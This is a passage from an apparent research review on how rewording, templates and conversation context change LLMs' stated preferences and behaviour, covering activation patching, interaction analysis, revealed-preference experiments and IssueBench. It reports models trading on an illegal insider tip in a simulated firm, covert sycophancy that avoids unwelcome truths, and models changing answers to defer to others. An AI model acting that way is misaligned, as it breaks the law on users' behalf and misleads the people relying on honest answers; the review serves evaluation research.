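Psychologists call this kind of projection a decision study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to find out where the variance lies before spending the rest of the budget. Adding questions, wordings or repeats requires more calls to the model, so researchers can trade one for another. In Hung's case, going from five repeats to ten would double the number of calls and raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while going from five instruments to ten would raise it to 0.516 for the same number of calls.

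The figure of 38 assumes that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as the first five did. More variations on forced choice would probably add little, since self-prediction gave almost the same results as forced choice.

The low coefficients also apply only to what sets one model apart from others. If the question is which outcomes a single model prefers, the preferences it shares with other models can count as signal, and the instrument-by-outcome variance then adds to the error. The same calculation gives about 0.21 for one instrument used once and 0.65 for five instruments with five repeats, compared with 0.051 and 0.348. A model's overall ranking of the outcomes is therefore more dependable than the low coefficients imply, but most of the dependable part is common to all the models.

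The instruments also distinguished between the models much more reliably on some outcomes than on others. Hung calculated a separate coefficient of this reliability for each outcome. It was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.305 for shutdown. For four outcomes, including memory loss and the deletion of a model's weights, it was zero. The models may all have felt much the same about such an outcome, or the differences between them may have changed with every instrument, so a zero doesn't mean that they were indifferent.

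### Missing answers and missing instruments

The variance calculation requires a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat, so it excludes three of the eight models (Claude, Llama and Hermes) because too few of their replies could be scored. Only 63.3% of Claude's replies were usable, and it refused to answer 18.4% of the time. On the exchange-rate instrument, all of Claude's scorable answers were exactly zero, so it expressed no preference between the outcomes.

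The 87.6% therefore describes five models that answered nearly everything, and it might have been different with the other three. Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its exchange-rate answers were also zero, so those answers show little about its preferences on that instrument. But the share stayed at or above 81% whichever single instrument Hung removed, so these answers can't explain most of the effect.

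Five models are also too few for a precise coefficient. Gringras calculated one for the overall safety scores of six models and got 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to tell whether the models' safety scores depend almost entirely on the test or are quite reliable.

Hung's result doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format either, because the instruments also differed in wording and task. Each instrument used only one wording, so some of the 87.6% could be an effect of phrasing that rewording a single instrument would also produce.

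Hung also planned a behavioural test, in which the model would choose between options with penalties or rewards while carrying out a task, but never built it. The study therefore can't show whether a model's actions are steadier than its words.

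## What rewording changes inside the model

A model receives text as tokens, so two differently worded sentences with the same meaning are different inputs. To give both the same answer, the model's calculations have to cancel out the difference, and training doesn't guarantee that they will.

The model runs its calculations through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's numbers separately. The model computes its answer from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, so a rewording earlier in the prompt affects the answer only if its effect reaches that position.

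### Activation patching

Comparing hidden states shows that two wordings differ inside the model, but many of those differences may not matter for the answer. Activation patching tests which ones do. It replaces some of the numbers in one run of the model (its activations) with those from another run. Huang and colleagues applied it to their policy statements in four steps:

1. They ran the model on the original statement and stored its activations.
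2. They ran it on the reworded statement and recorded the probabilities of the seven possible answers.
3. They ran the reworded statement again, but replaced one activation with the stored one and let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. They measured how close the new probabilities were to those for the original statement.

They did this at every layer for three activations: the attention output, the MLP output and the output of the whole layer, which they call the block output. They replaced activations only at the last position of the prompt. Rewording often changes the number of tokens, so earlier positions in the two prompts don't line up.

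The restoration score is the share of the shift that the replacement undoes. If $d_0$ is the Wasserstein distance between the answers to the original and reworded statements, and $d_{int}$ is the distance that remains after the replacement, then

$$R = 1-\frac{d_{int}}{d_0}$$

Suppose a rewording moves the answers by 0.8 of a point. If a replacement reduces that distance to 0.2, R is 0.75. A score near 1 means the original answers have almost fully returned, and a score near 0 means the replacement made almost no difference. A negative score means the replacement moved the answers further from the originals. If the distance grows to 1.2, for example, R is -0.5.

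The score becomes erratic when the original shift is tiny. If a rewording moves the answers by only 0.05 and a replacement adds another 0.05, R is -1, even though the answers have barely changed. The method therefore requires pairs of statements with clearly different answers. For this reason, Huang and colleagues tested only negations and opposites in the two larger models, and a wider set of rewrites in the two smaller ones.

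### Where the original answer comes back

The results were broadly similar for all four models and every rewrite tested. Replacing block outputs in the middle to late layers restored the original answers best. Replacing only the attention or MLP output was much less effective, and in the larger models it mostly moved the answer towards neutral instead of back to the original stance. Huang and colleagues expected this because a block output contains everything the model has computed at that position so far. The attention and MLP outputs are single additions to it, so the rest of the calculation can bring the shift back.

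Part of this pattern would appear with any rewording. Both prompts end with the same token, so their hidden states at the last position are identical before the first layer, and swapping them there would give a score of 0. After the last layer, this hidden state fully determines the answer, so swapping it would give a score of 1. The score must rise in between, and the experiment shows roughly where.

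Huang and colleagues infer from the similar results that different rewrites shift the answer through largely the same mechanism in the later layers. But every answer has to pass through the last position, so the results could look alike even if passive and cleft rewrites affected the earlier layers quite differently.

For negations and opposites, Huang and colleagues patched only the pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its answer. Restoring the original answer makes the model respond to "should not be able to request" as if the "not" were missing. For the two larger models, the experiment therefore shows only where a correct response can be undone. The evidence about unwanted effects of wording comes from the two 4B models.

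### Where the difference begins

Huang and colleagues say that patching the last position finds places where the original answer can be restored, but not where the shift originated. Correcting the total on a bill has the same limitation, because it fixes the amount due without showing which entry was wrong.

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) gave three Llama models short prompts that listed, for example, a glyph called sigma and a fruit called orange, and then asked for one of the two. The paired prompts differed only in the word that said which one to return. Replacing the hidden state at that word changed the answer from the earliest layers up to a certain depth, and almost never after that. Replacing the hidden state at the last position had almost no effect before that depth and began to change the answer only after it. A test of only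 the last position would therefore have missed the decisive difference in the early layers, which was at the changed word.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five phrasings of a counting instruction on Llama 3.2 3B. The original phrasing produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced the correct answer, 10. Just before the layer that writes the answer, the leading answer was 10 both for the phrasing that produced 14 and for one that produced 10. The paper concludes that something earlier in the model triggers the error.

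The best layers to retrain to reduce a wording effect can also differ from the layers where researchers find it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied a small model that answers questions about X-rays. In one case it answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" but no to "Is pleural fluid present?" They found a feature, a recurring pattern in the hidden state, that was inactive at layer 17 for the first question and strongly active for the second. Removing this change undid 28% of the shift and restored the "yes", while doing the same with randomly chosen features undid 8% on average. But when they trained the model to answer paraphrases consistently, retraining the early layers reduced the differences more than retraining the layers around the feature.

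Two further checks would strengthen the result for policy statements. Huang and colleagues inserted activations from the original run into the reworded one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore an answer. Inserting activations from the reworded run into the original one would test whether the original activation is necessary. Patching every position, not just the last, could show where the shift starts. Patching every position would be easiest when the rewording replaces one token with another, because the rest of the sentence would still line up.

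Even then, a component that looks important may only pass on or amplify a signal from elsewhere. To address this, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, transplanted parameters instead of activations from a model trained to follow instructions into a counterpart without that training. They traced the ability to follow instructions to early layers, while middle layers collected the signal and later ones acted on it. They didn't study rewording, but their results are another reason not to treat the middle and late layers as the source.

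### Following two prompts through the layers

Patching doesn't explain why a difference in wording survives long enough to affect the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this question by treating the model as a continuous function, in which a small enough change to the input causes only a small change to the output. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the next token is *y*. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a straight line, gives

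$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)$$

The gradient, $\nabla\log\pi$, is how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the difference has an approximate upper limit:

$$\left|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right|\lesssim\left\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right\|\cdot\left\|h_1-h_0\right\|$$

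If the hidden states of two prompts are close together and the gradient is modest, the model must give both prompts nearly the same answer. Liu and Chu measured both quantities in eleven older or small models, using twelve templates for the same multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this, so the limit on how much the answers could differ still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models don't group equivalent prompts this way, so the answers need not match.

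Within each family, models with higher limits also tended to be more sensitive to the prompt. Typing errors usually caused the largest distances, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, and then by replaced words. Romanou and colleagues likewise found that typing errors lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did.

But a high limit allows a large change in the answer without meaning that one happens. Hidden states can be far apart and still produce the same answer if they differ in a direction that doesn't affect it. The actual difference between the two final answers is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a limit that rises from layer to layer is getting looser, and doesn't show that the model is becoming more sensitive. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

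The growing distance may partly reflect longer vectors. If two hidden states double in length but keep the same angle between them, the distance between them doubles. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to the same length before comparing them, but used raw distances for the language models. Studies that measured similarity rather than distance found a different pattern. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), paraphrases were dissimilar in the early layers and similar in the central ones. *TokDrift* (2025), which rewrote code without changing what it does, found that similarity was mostly high in the middle layers and fell again in the last layer. Models may therefore bring their representations of equivalent prompts closer together through part of the network.

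Liu and Chu also tested the effect of the distance directly, by overwriting one prompt's hidden state with the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between equivalent prompts, or a typical factor of 12 in probability. Overwriting a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, or a factor of about 2. This method is close to Huang and colleagues' and has the same limitation. Later replacement works better partly because fewer layers remain for the difference to return.

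The function-based account explains how a small change of wording can persist and affect the answer. It doesn't predict which rewordings will reverse an opinion or which way they will push it.

### Unstable combinations of words

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how words combine to produce an answer. An interaction is the effect a group of words has together, beyond the effects of the smaller groups within it. Their example is "green hand", which can mean a beginner although neither word means that alone.

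They measure interactions by hiding words and recalculating the score *v*, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. For two words *a* and *b*, the interaction is

$$I_{ab}=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$$

where each term is the score with only those words visible. Suppose the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" and 1.5 with both. The interaction is then 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. Larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting, and all the interactions together add up to the change in score from hiding every word to showing them all.

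Qin and colleagues put each question into templates that differed only in details such as capital letters, then compared the interactions, meaning the combined effects of groups of words. One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the template changed, the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to -0.06. The model's answer changed from dogs to chickens.

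When a model's answer changed, about half of its important interactions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Another 43 to 47% kept their direction but more than doubled in strength or lost more than half of it, and only 3 to 7% stayed similar. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. This is possible because different effects can add up to the same total, as 0.9 − 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.3 do. A model can therefore give the same answer to two wordings for different reasons, and a third wording might still change it.

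Across 50 open models, interactions among many words were the least stable. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were steadier overall, mainly because their interactions among a few words were steadier. The instability of interactions among many words might help explain why the models that Huang and colleagues tested had so much trouble with a negation inside a wh-cleft, where the "not" has to combine with words spread across the sentence, but nobody has measured the interactions in those statements.

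The method describes how the answer depends on the words, but not which layers are responsible. The interactions would add up to the correct total for any function of the words, so the exact match doesn't show that a model works by combining these groups. Better evidence is that the largest 3 to 5% of the interactions alone closely reproduced the scores. Most of the tests changed only the formatting of multiple-choice questions. Qin and colleagues tried paraphrases on one set of open-ended requests and found the same differences between kinds of model.

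### The same mechanism at different strengths

Another explanation is that different wordings activate the same mechanism to different degrees. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied attention heads, the parallel units in the attention step. They found that the output of some heads, when translated into words, described the task. For a question about a capital city, for instance, a head's output translated as "cities". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples.

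Prompts that led to wrong answers activated these heads less strongly. In one task, the model had to name a product's maker. When asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gave the film's title instead of Dodge. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to a task signal too weak to override an ordinary association. When they strengthened the heads using activations from successful prompts, some failed prompts produced the right answer.

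These were mostly simple tasks with one correct answer, and the heads accounted for 10 to 90% of performance, depending on the task. A weak task signal more plausibly explains why opinions change when researchers reword the instruction than when they reword the statement. Huang and colleagues used the same instruction with every statement, so the task was equally clear each time, but the answers still changed.

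## Ways of getting an answer from behaviour, and how far wording moves it

Nearly all the responses so far were stated opinions or answers to factual questions. Tests of behaviour differ in how much the model has to do. In the simplest, it picks one of two actions in a short story, and the test ends there. In more demanding ones, it writes a text, carries out a job it has chosen, or works on its own with files and tools. The more the model does, the closer the test is to ordinary use, but the more the result depends on things other than its stance, such as how well it follows instructions.

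### Choices in described dilemmas

*Alignment Revisited* compared models' general principles with their decisions in particular scenarios. One general question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenario, the model controlled a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved and hit one other person. In a second version, swerving would hit two people. The model could only reply A or B.

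The dataset has 23 general questions about matters such as morality, risk and fairness, each with ten paraphrases and several scenarios. A model's stated preference is the share of paraphrases in which it endorses a principle, and its revealed preference is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the matching option. The deviation is the gap between the two, so a model that endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1, which reversed itself completely on one question, and almost the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

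Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. A person can accept one death to save five but not two. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model played a man called Peter, who had to choose between a very attractive woman and one who earned more. Someone could believe that most people put looks first and still, as Peter, choose the woman who earned more.

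The study also provides little evidence on how wording affects behaviour, because it included paraphrases of only the general questions. The scenarios differed in their facts, such as the number of people in danger, so a changed choice could be a sensible response to a different situation.

### Writing about an issue

An essay gives a model far more room to show a stance than a single-letter answer does. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), some of whom had tested the Political Compass, built a large set of writing requests from what people really type. They started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of chatbot conversations and used GPT-4 to find the political ones. They grouped these by topic and extracted 212 issues, ranging from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.

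Four annotators then turned users' requests for help with writing into 3,916 templates by replacing the issue with a blank. They kept the original spelling, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". Each issue has three framings. The neutral one only names the issue, while the other two add a phrase such as "being a good idea" or "being a bad idea". Combining every template, issue and framing gives 2,490,576 prompts. The team tested ten models using 1,000 of the templates, which gave 636,000 prompts per model.

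Llama 3.1 70B rated the stance of every text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. Checked against human ratings, it often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

The neutral framing is the most informative because the user hasn't asked for a side. Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a stance on an issue if at least half of its texts got the same rating. By this standard, every model had a stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had a stance on 180 of the 212 issues: it was neutral on 69 and took a side on 111. It wrote against domestic violence and racism, but nearly all its texts on gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions were also in favour, though these issues divide American voters.

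When the framing did favour a side, the models usually followed it. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly in favour of 167 issues with the positive framing and mostly against 197 with the negative one. Chalkidis (2026) argues in *Templated or fully synthetic?* that one-sided writing requests mainly measure compliance with an instruction. But failures to comply can still be informative. The more purely favourable texts a model wrote by default, the fewer purely critical ones it wrote when the prompt called the issue bad, with a correlation of -0.58 across issues and models.

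### Choosing a task and then doing it

A writing request doesn't let a model choose its task. *AI Revealed Preferences* gave twenty models that choice in three experiments, with models ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Options | Wording of the choice | What the model did next | Choices per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short and a long version of one task | "Pick one task to complete" | Completed the chosen list | 900 |
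| Two questions | "Which question do you prefer to answer?" | Answered the chosen question | 900 |
| Two work tasks from different industries | "we'd like to know which one you'd prefer" | Began the chosen task | 720 |

In the first experiment, the long version always had twice as many items as the short one. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). The team compared tedious and creative tasks that needed answers of equal length. If a model chose the short version only because it meant writing less, it would do so equally often for both kinds of task.

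The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The team added 20 "leisure" questions by letting models write essays on any topic, then having Llama 3.3 70B write questions that those essays might answer. The work tasks in the third experiment came from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. To save money, the team cut off replies to these tasks after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

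The team turned the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each option has a fixed attractiveness, $\beta$. If the model sees option A first and option B second, the probability that it chooses A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\alpha)}}$$

The term $\alpha$ is the model's bias towards whichever option comes first. If A comes second, $\alpha$ counts against it. The software finds the values that best fit all the choices, and the team converted them into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

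Suppose A is 200 points more attractive than B, and the model has a bias of 300 points towards the first option. It will choose A 95% of the time when A comes first but only 36% of the time when A comes second. Randomising the order and averaging gives 65%. Without the bias, it would be 76%, so averaging alone makes the preference look weaker than it is. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating the preference and the order bias separately.

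The correction mattered a lot for some models. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, so it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 99.6% of the time. With a bias that large, most choices provide almost no information about the tasks, even after the correction. The average size of the bias on these tasks was 417 points for models that didn't reason before answering and 101 for those that did or could.

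Several preferences appeared in most or all of the models:

- **Tedium:** models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the gap was larger in more capable models.
- **Leisure:** nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, often by hundreds of points. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments did badly in all twenty.
- **Unwelcome truths:** a question whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear lost about 310 points. The team calls this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the question instead of flattering the user.
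- **Work:** professional, scientific and technical tasks came out on top and real estate at the bottom, though models agreed less about work than about questions.

More capable models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When the team left out models with a strong position bias, this trend held up reasonably well for the questions but became too weak to distinguish from chance for the work tasks.

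The choices are easier to establish than the reasons for them. The tedious tasks all had checkable answers, so a longer list also meant more chances to make a mistake, and the models may have been avoiding errors rather than boredom. A model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, which could explain part of the gap between them. The team warns that the preferences may come from features that correlate with its labels.

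### Does a choice need consequences?

*AI Revealed Preferences* objects that the car scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* reveal no preference, because the model had no reason to think it controlled a car and nothing happened after it answered. Economists distrust such answers because people often say they would pay for something and then don't. A fairer test gives people what they choose, so they have a reason to choose what they want. The twenty models likewise had to do the tasks they picked.

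But those models also began by stating a choice, as the paper acknowledges. They wrote A or B on the first line, before doing any of the work, and in two of the three experiments the prompt asked directly which option they preferred. Up to that point, the test is hard to tell apart from a questionnaire. The work that follows can make the choice more revealing only if expecting that work changes how likely the model is to choose A or B.

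It might do so, because the prompt states that the model will have to continue with the task. But it is unclear how much of a burden 160 temperature conversions are for a model. Researchers could test this by offering the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the work. If the choices stayed the same, the hypothetical version would be just as good a measure.

The objection is therefore a reason to treat hypothetical choices as weaker evidence, but not to discard them. Regardless of whether the choices have consequences, results from the task experiments apply more directly to ordinary use than a decision about a runaway car does, because these models answer questions and do office work every day.

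Neither study reworded the choice it was designed to measure. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, models chose well-written questions more often than badly written ones, so rewriting a question could make a model more likely to choose it, even if the meaning stays the same.

### The same issue in a thousand templates

The writing experiment provides the most evidence on how behaviour changes with the prompt. Röttger and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of templates by repeating the analysis with random subsets. With 250 templates instead of 1,000, the distribution of stances on each issue was almost the same. The average divergence was 0.001 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, smaller than the 0.003 they found between models of different sizes from the same family.

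This shows that the total is steady, but individual texts may vary. A model counts as having a stance if at least half of its texts get the same rating. If it supports an issue in 60% of its texts and is neutral in the other 40%, two texts from different templates will take the same stance only 52% of the time. But the share of supportive texts across 250 templates will have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a second set of 250 would give nearly the same result.

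The team left differences between templates to future research, so nobody knows how often a typical switch of template changes the stance. That rate would also be hard to interpret, because the templates aren't paraphrases of each other. One is for an essay and another is for "a very bad and chaotic rap". A balanced essay and a one-sided rap on the same issue could both be good responses.

Averaging has another limit. Let $\mu$ be the model's real average stance on an issue, $t_j$ the effect of template *j*, and *b* an effect that all the templates share. The average over *n* templates, leaving out sampling noise, is

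$$\bar y=\mu+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}t_j$$

If the separate effects vary around zero with variance $\tau^2$, the last term has variance $\tau^2/n$. Adding templates therefore shrinks that term but not the shared effect.

Chalkidis compared templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote freely, using the same six topics and three tasks: writing a text, giving information and sharing an opinion. Three other models rated the replies from -2 to 2. When a neutral prompt asked for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini scored -1.63 with the templates, a strong lean towards urgent action, but only -0.39 with the freely written prompts.

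All 50 templates for that task contained the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". Chalkidis thinks the model took this to mean that the problem is serious. Averaging over the templates couldn't remove the effect, because they all contained the phrase. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, the two kinds of neutral prompt gave results 0.42 points apart on average. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference.

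These phrases were written for the new study, so the figures don't show that the original issues have a bias of the same size. The freely written prompts may also have affected the replies, for example if their even-handed tone encouraged balance. But the comparison shows that a stance can look very steady across templates and still depend on a phrase they share.

### Rewording a dilemma about a dog and an e-book reader

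Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) test rewording more closely in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They wrote 285 short dilemmas in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The model says which it would deal with first. As in the car scenarios, nothing happens after it answers.

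Four human raters always chose the object. Nine models, with little or no reasoning beforehand, chose the person or animal in 7% to 79% of their answers. Two smaller sets of control questions suggest the choices depend on the facts. Models mostly saved the fragile object when a sturdier object replaced the living being, and they mostly saved the living being when it was in real danger.

To test the effect of wording, the team had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite every dilemma once. The rewrites had to keep all the facts and numbers and the order of the two options. Two other models then checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. The team excluded any rewrite that failed a check, which left 262. They also read 50 of these and found no change of meaning.

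Four models answered each rewrite four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal, and how often a model made the same choice in all four answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Original wording | Change after rewording, in points (95% interval) | Same choice four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | -3.0 (-6.3 to 0.3) | 65% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 2.1 (-4.8 to 9.1) | 62% |
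| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | -1.1 (-5.6 to 3.8) | 65% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | -5.6 (-22.3 to 9.8) | 90% |

All four intervals include zero, so the team detected no reliable shift, but wording could still have an effect. The interval for Jev, a model built to make decisions instead of writing text, includes a fall of 22 points. The intervals are wide because the 262 rewrites cover only 34 separate scenes, and the analysis has to treat each scene as a unit. Many of the dilemmas are near copies, with a different breed of dog or a person of a different age.

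On about a third of the prompts, the three chat models switched between the two choices even though the wording was identical (last column). Anyone relying on a single answer could therefore get a different one without rewording the question, although the models' overall rates hardly moved.

Other changes had much larger effects. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal in 31% of its answers, compared with 3% at the highest reasoning setting. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted one sentence saying that living beings should come before property into the reasoning of four models. This raised the share of answers favouring the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points compared with inserting a neutral sentence. A sentence that gives a reason for one option can therefore change choices substantially, even where paraphrasing has little visible effect.

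### A decision that changed with a company's name

Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reports a very different result. The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, used a well-known simulation in which a model manages a struggling firm's investments. A colleague tips the model off about a merger that isn't public yet, and the model can either trade on the tip, which is illegal, or leave it alone. The model acts as the firm's trading agent rather than just picking an option in a story, although no real money is involved.

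Aithos ran 36 variations of the scenario 300 times each on seven models from 2025 or earlier. When only the firm's name changed, Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 43.0% of runs for Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per name, two such rates would typically differ by only three or four points by chance.

Changes to wording and grammar had even larger effects than changes to company names. Three models went from never trading illegally to doing so in 70 to 88% of runs, depending on the variation. But some variations changed more than the wording. In the example Aithos published, a 7% loss became an 8% loss, and a "surprise merger announcement" became a major acquisition that the company would announce "tomorrow". The second tip is arguably more urgent. The result for company names is easier to interpret,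 because a company's name is no reason to break the law.

The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic never traded illegally under any variation. Aithos notes that their steadiness in this scenario doesn't show they are steady in general.

Models that work on their own with tools fall between these extremes. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), small models received files about public services and could decide what to do. Each kept its general pattern of behaviour under every rewording of the prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B kept producing documents without ever stopping, while Qwen2.5 7B mostly reread the files. But the rates changed a great deal. The share of runs in which Llama produced something ranged from 30% to 100%. In one scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording and all with another.

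### How behaviour can be steady and unsteady at once

These results are compatible partly because the researchers changed different things. Li and colleagues reworded the sentences but kept every fact. Changing a company name changes a fact, even if an irrelevant one, and leaves the rest of the wording as it was. Changing the writing template changes the task. A model could handle one of these changes well and another badly.

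This can't be the whole explanation, because Aithos found its largest effects when it changed the wording. The number of situations also matters. Aithos studied one scenario in many versions, so the effect of each version was visible. Li and colleagues studied 34 scenes with one rewording of each dilemma and compared the overall rates, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. If rewording typically moved the rate in each scene by 15 points, up or down at random, the average over 34 scenes would typically move by only 15/√34, or about 2.6 points. The overall rates for the three chat models moved by 1 to 3 points, so sizeable shifts within individual scenes remain possible.

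How much a rewording changes a model's rate of misbehaviour also depends on the rate it starts from. When the firm's name changed from Meridian to Phoenix, the odds that Llama would trade illegally rose about tenfold, which took the rate from 43% to 88%. The same tenfold rise in odds would take a rate of 0.01% to only 0.1%, and 300 runs would probably not include a single case. A model that never misbehaves in a test may therefore be just as sensitive to wording as one whose behaviour varies widely, but misbehave too rarely for the test to show it.

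For a user, it usually matters most how steady a single reply is, because someone who needs a letter asks for only one. The average over many replies is more useful for describing a model's influence on millions of people. Averaging can also make actions seem steadier than words. Stated answers would look steadier too if researchers averaged them over 1,000 prompts, so a total that stays stable across writing templates is not evidence that writing is steadier than answering a questionnaire.

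## Words and actions tested for steadiness in the same models

Kocielnik and colleagues have come closest to testing how the same changes affect both words and actions in the same models. They gave eleven models a questionnaire and a matching task on each of four subjects, and compared the results between two settings. Behaviour was steadier than self-reports on two subjects and less steady on the other two. However, the study changed the conversation around the questions and tasks, not their wording.

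### Four tasks, each with its own questionnaire

The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Each model did four tasks adapted from research on people.

| Subject | Task | Measure | Policies in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Play 20 rounds of a card game, choosing how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties | Average number of cards | Avoid losses; seek gains |
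| Sycophancy | Answer 52 moral dilemmas, see a conflicting opinion, then answer again | Share of answers that change | Judge independently; defer when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answer 30 factual questions and rate confidence, then review the answers and rate it again | Accuracy of the confidence ratings, and how they change | Match confidence to accuracy; keep confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Take a text version of a test of automatic associations, covering six stereotypes | Strength of the stereotyped associations | Categorise without bias; go with intuition |

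The questionnaires followed the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their attitude to a specific action, the social pressure they feel, the control they think they have, and what they intend. A typical item was about intending to turn over cards carefully in this game. Models rated each item from 1 to 7 and filled in the questionnaire once for each of the two policies. Neither the questionnaire nor the task included an instruction to act consistently.

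In one setting, the model filled in the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation, so its answers were still in the text. In the other, it did the two in separate conversations. The team ran both settings with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed (the number that starts the random draw) and system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation). With two policies, this gave about 54 results per model and task in each setting.

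The team then correlated the results from the two settings. The correlation is close to 1 if the conditions that produced high scores in one setting also did so in the other. These are the averages over the models:

| Subject | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | -0.02 |
| Risk | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 |

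### Behaviour from training and behaviour from the conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that training fixes some behaviour, including implicit bias, so firmly that the conversation hardly affects it. In their account, other behaviour is largely a reaction to the text the model has just read, so it changes when that text changes.

Sycophancy is their main example of a reaction. Models almost never changed their answers to fit the other opinion after a questionnaire about judging independently. They changed 43% of their answers after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and 55% with no questionnaire. A general personality questionnaire that mentioned neither policy still lowered the rate to 17%. A sycophancy test that follows a questionnaire could therefore make a model look much less sycophantic than it is in ordinary use.

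The team also measured how much switching between the two policies changed the self-reports and the behaviour. For sycophancy, behaviour changed about eight times as much as the self-reports, while for implicit bias the self-reports changed about four times as much as behaviour. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of behaviour, but four tasks are too few to show that it holds generally.

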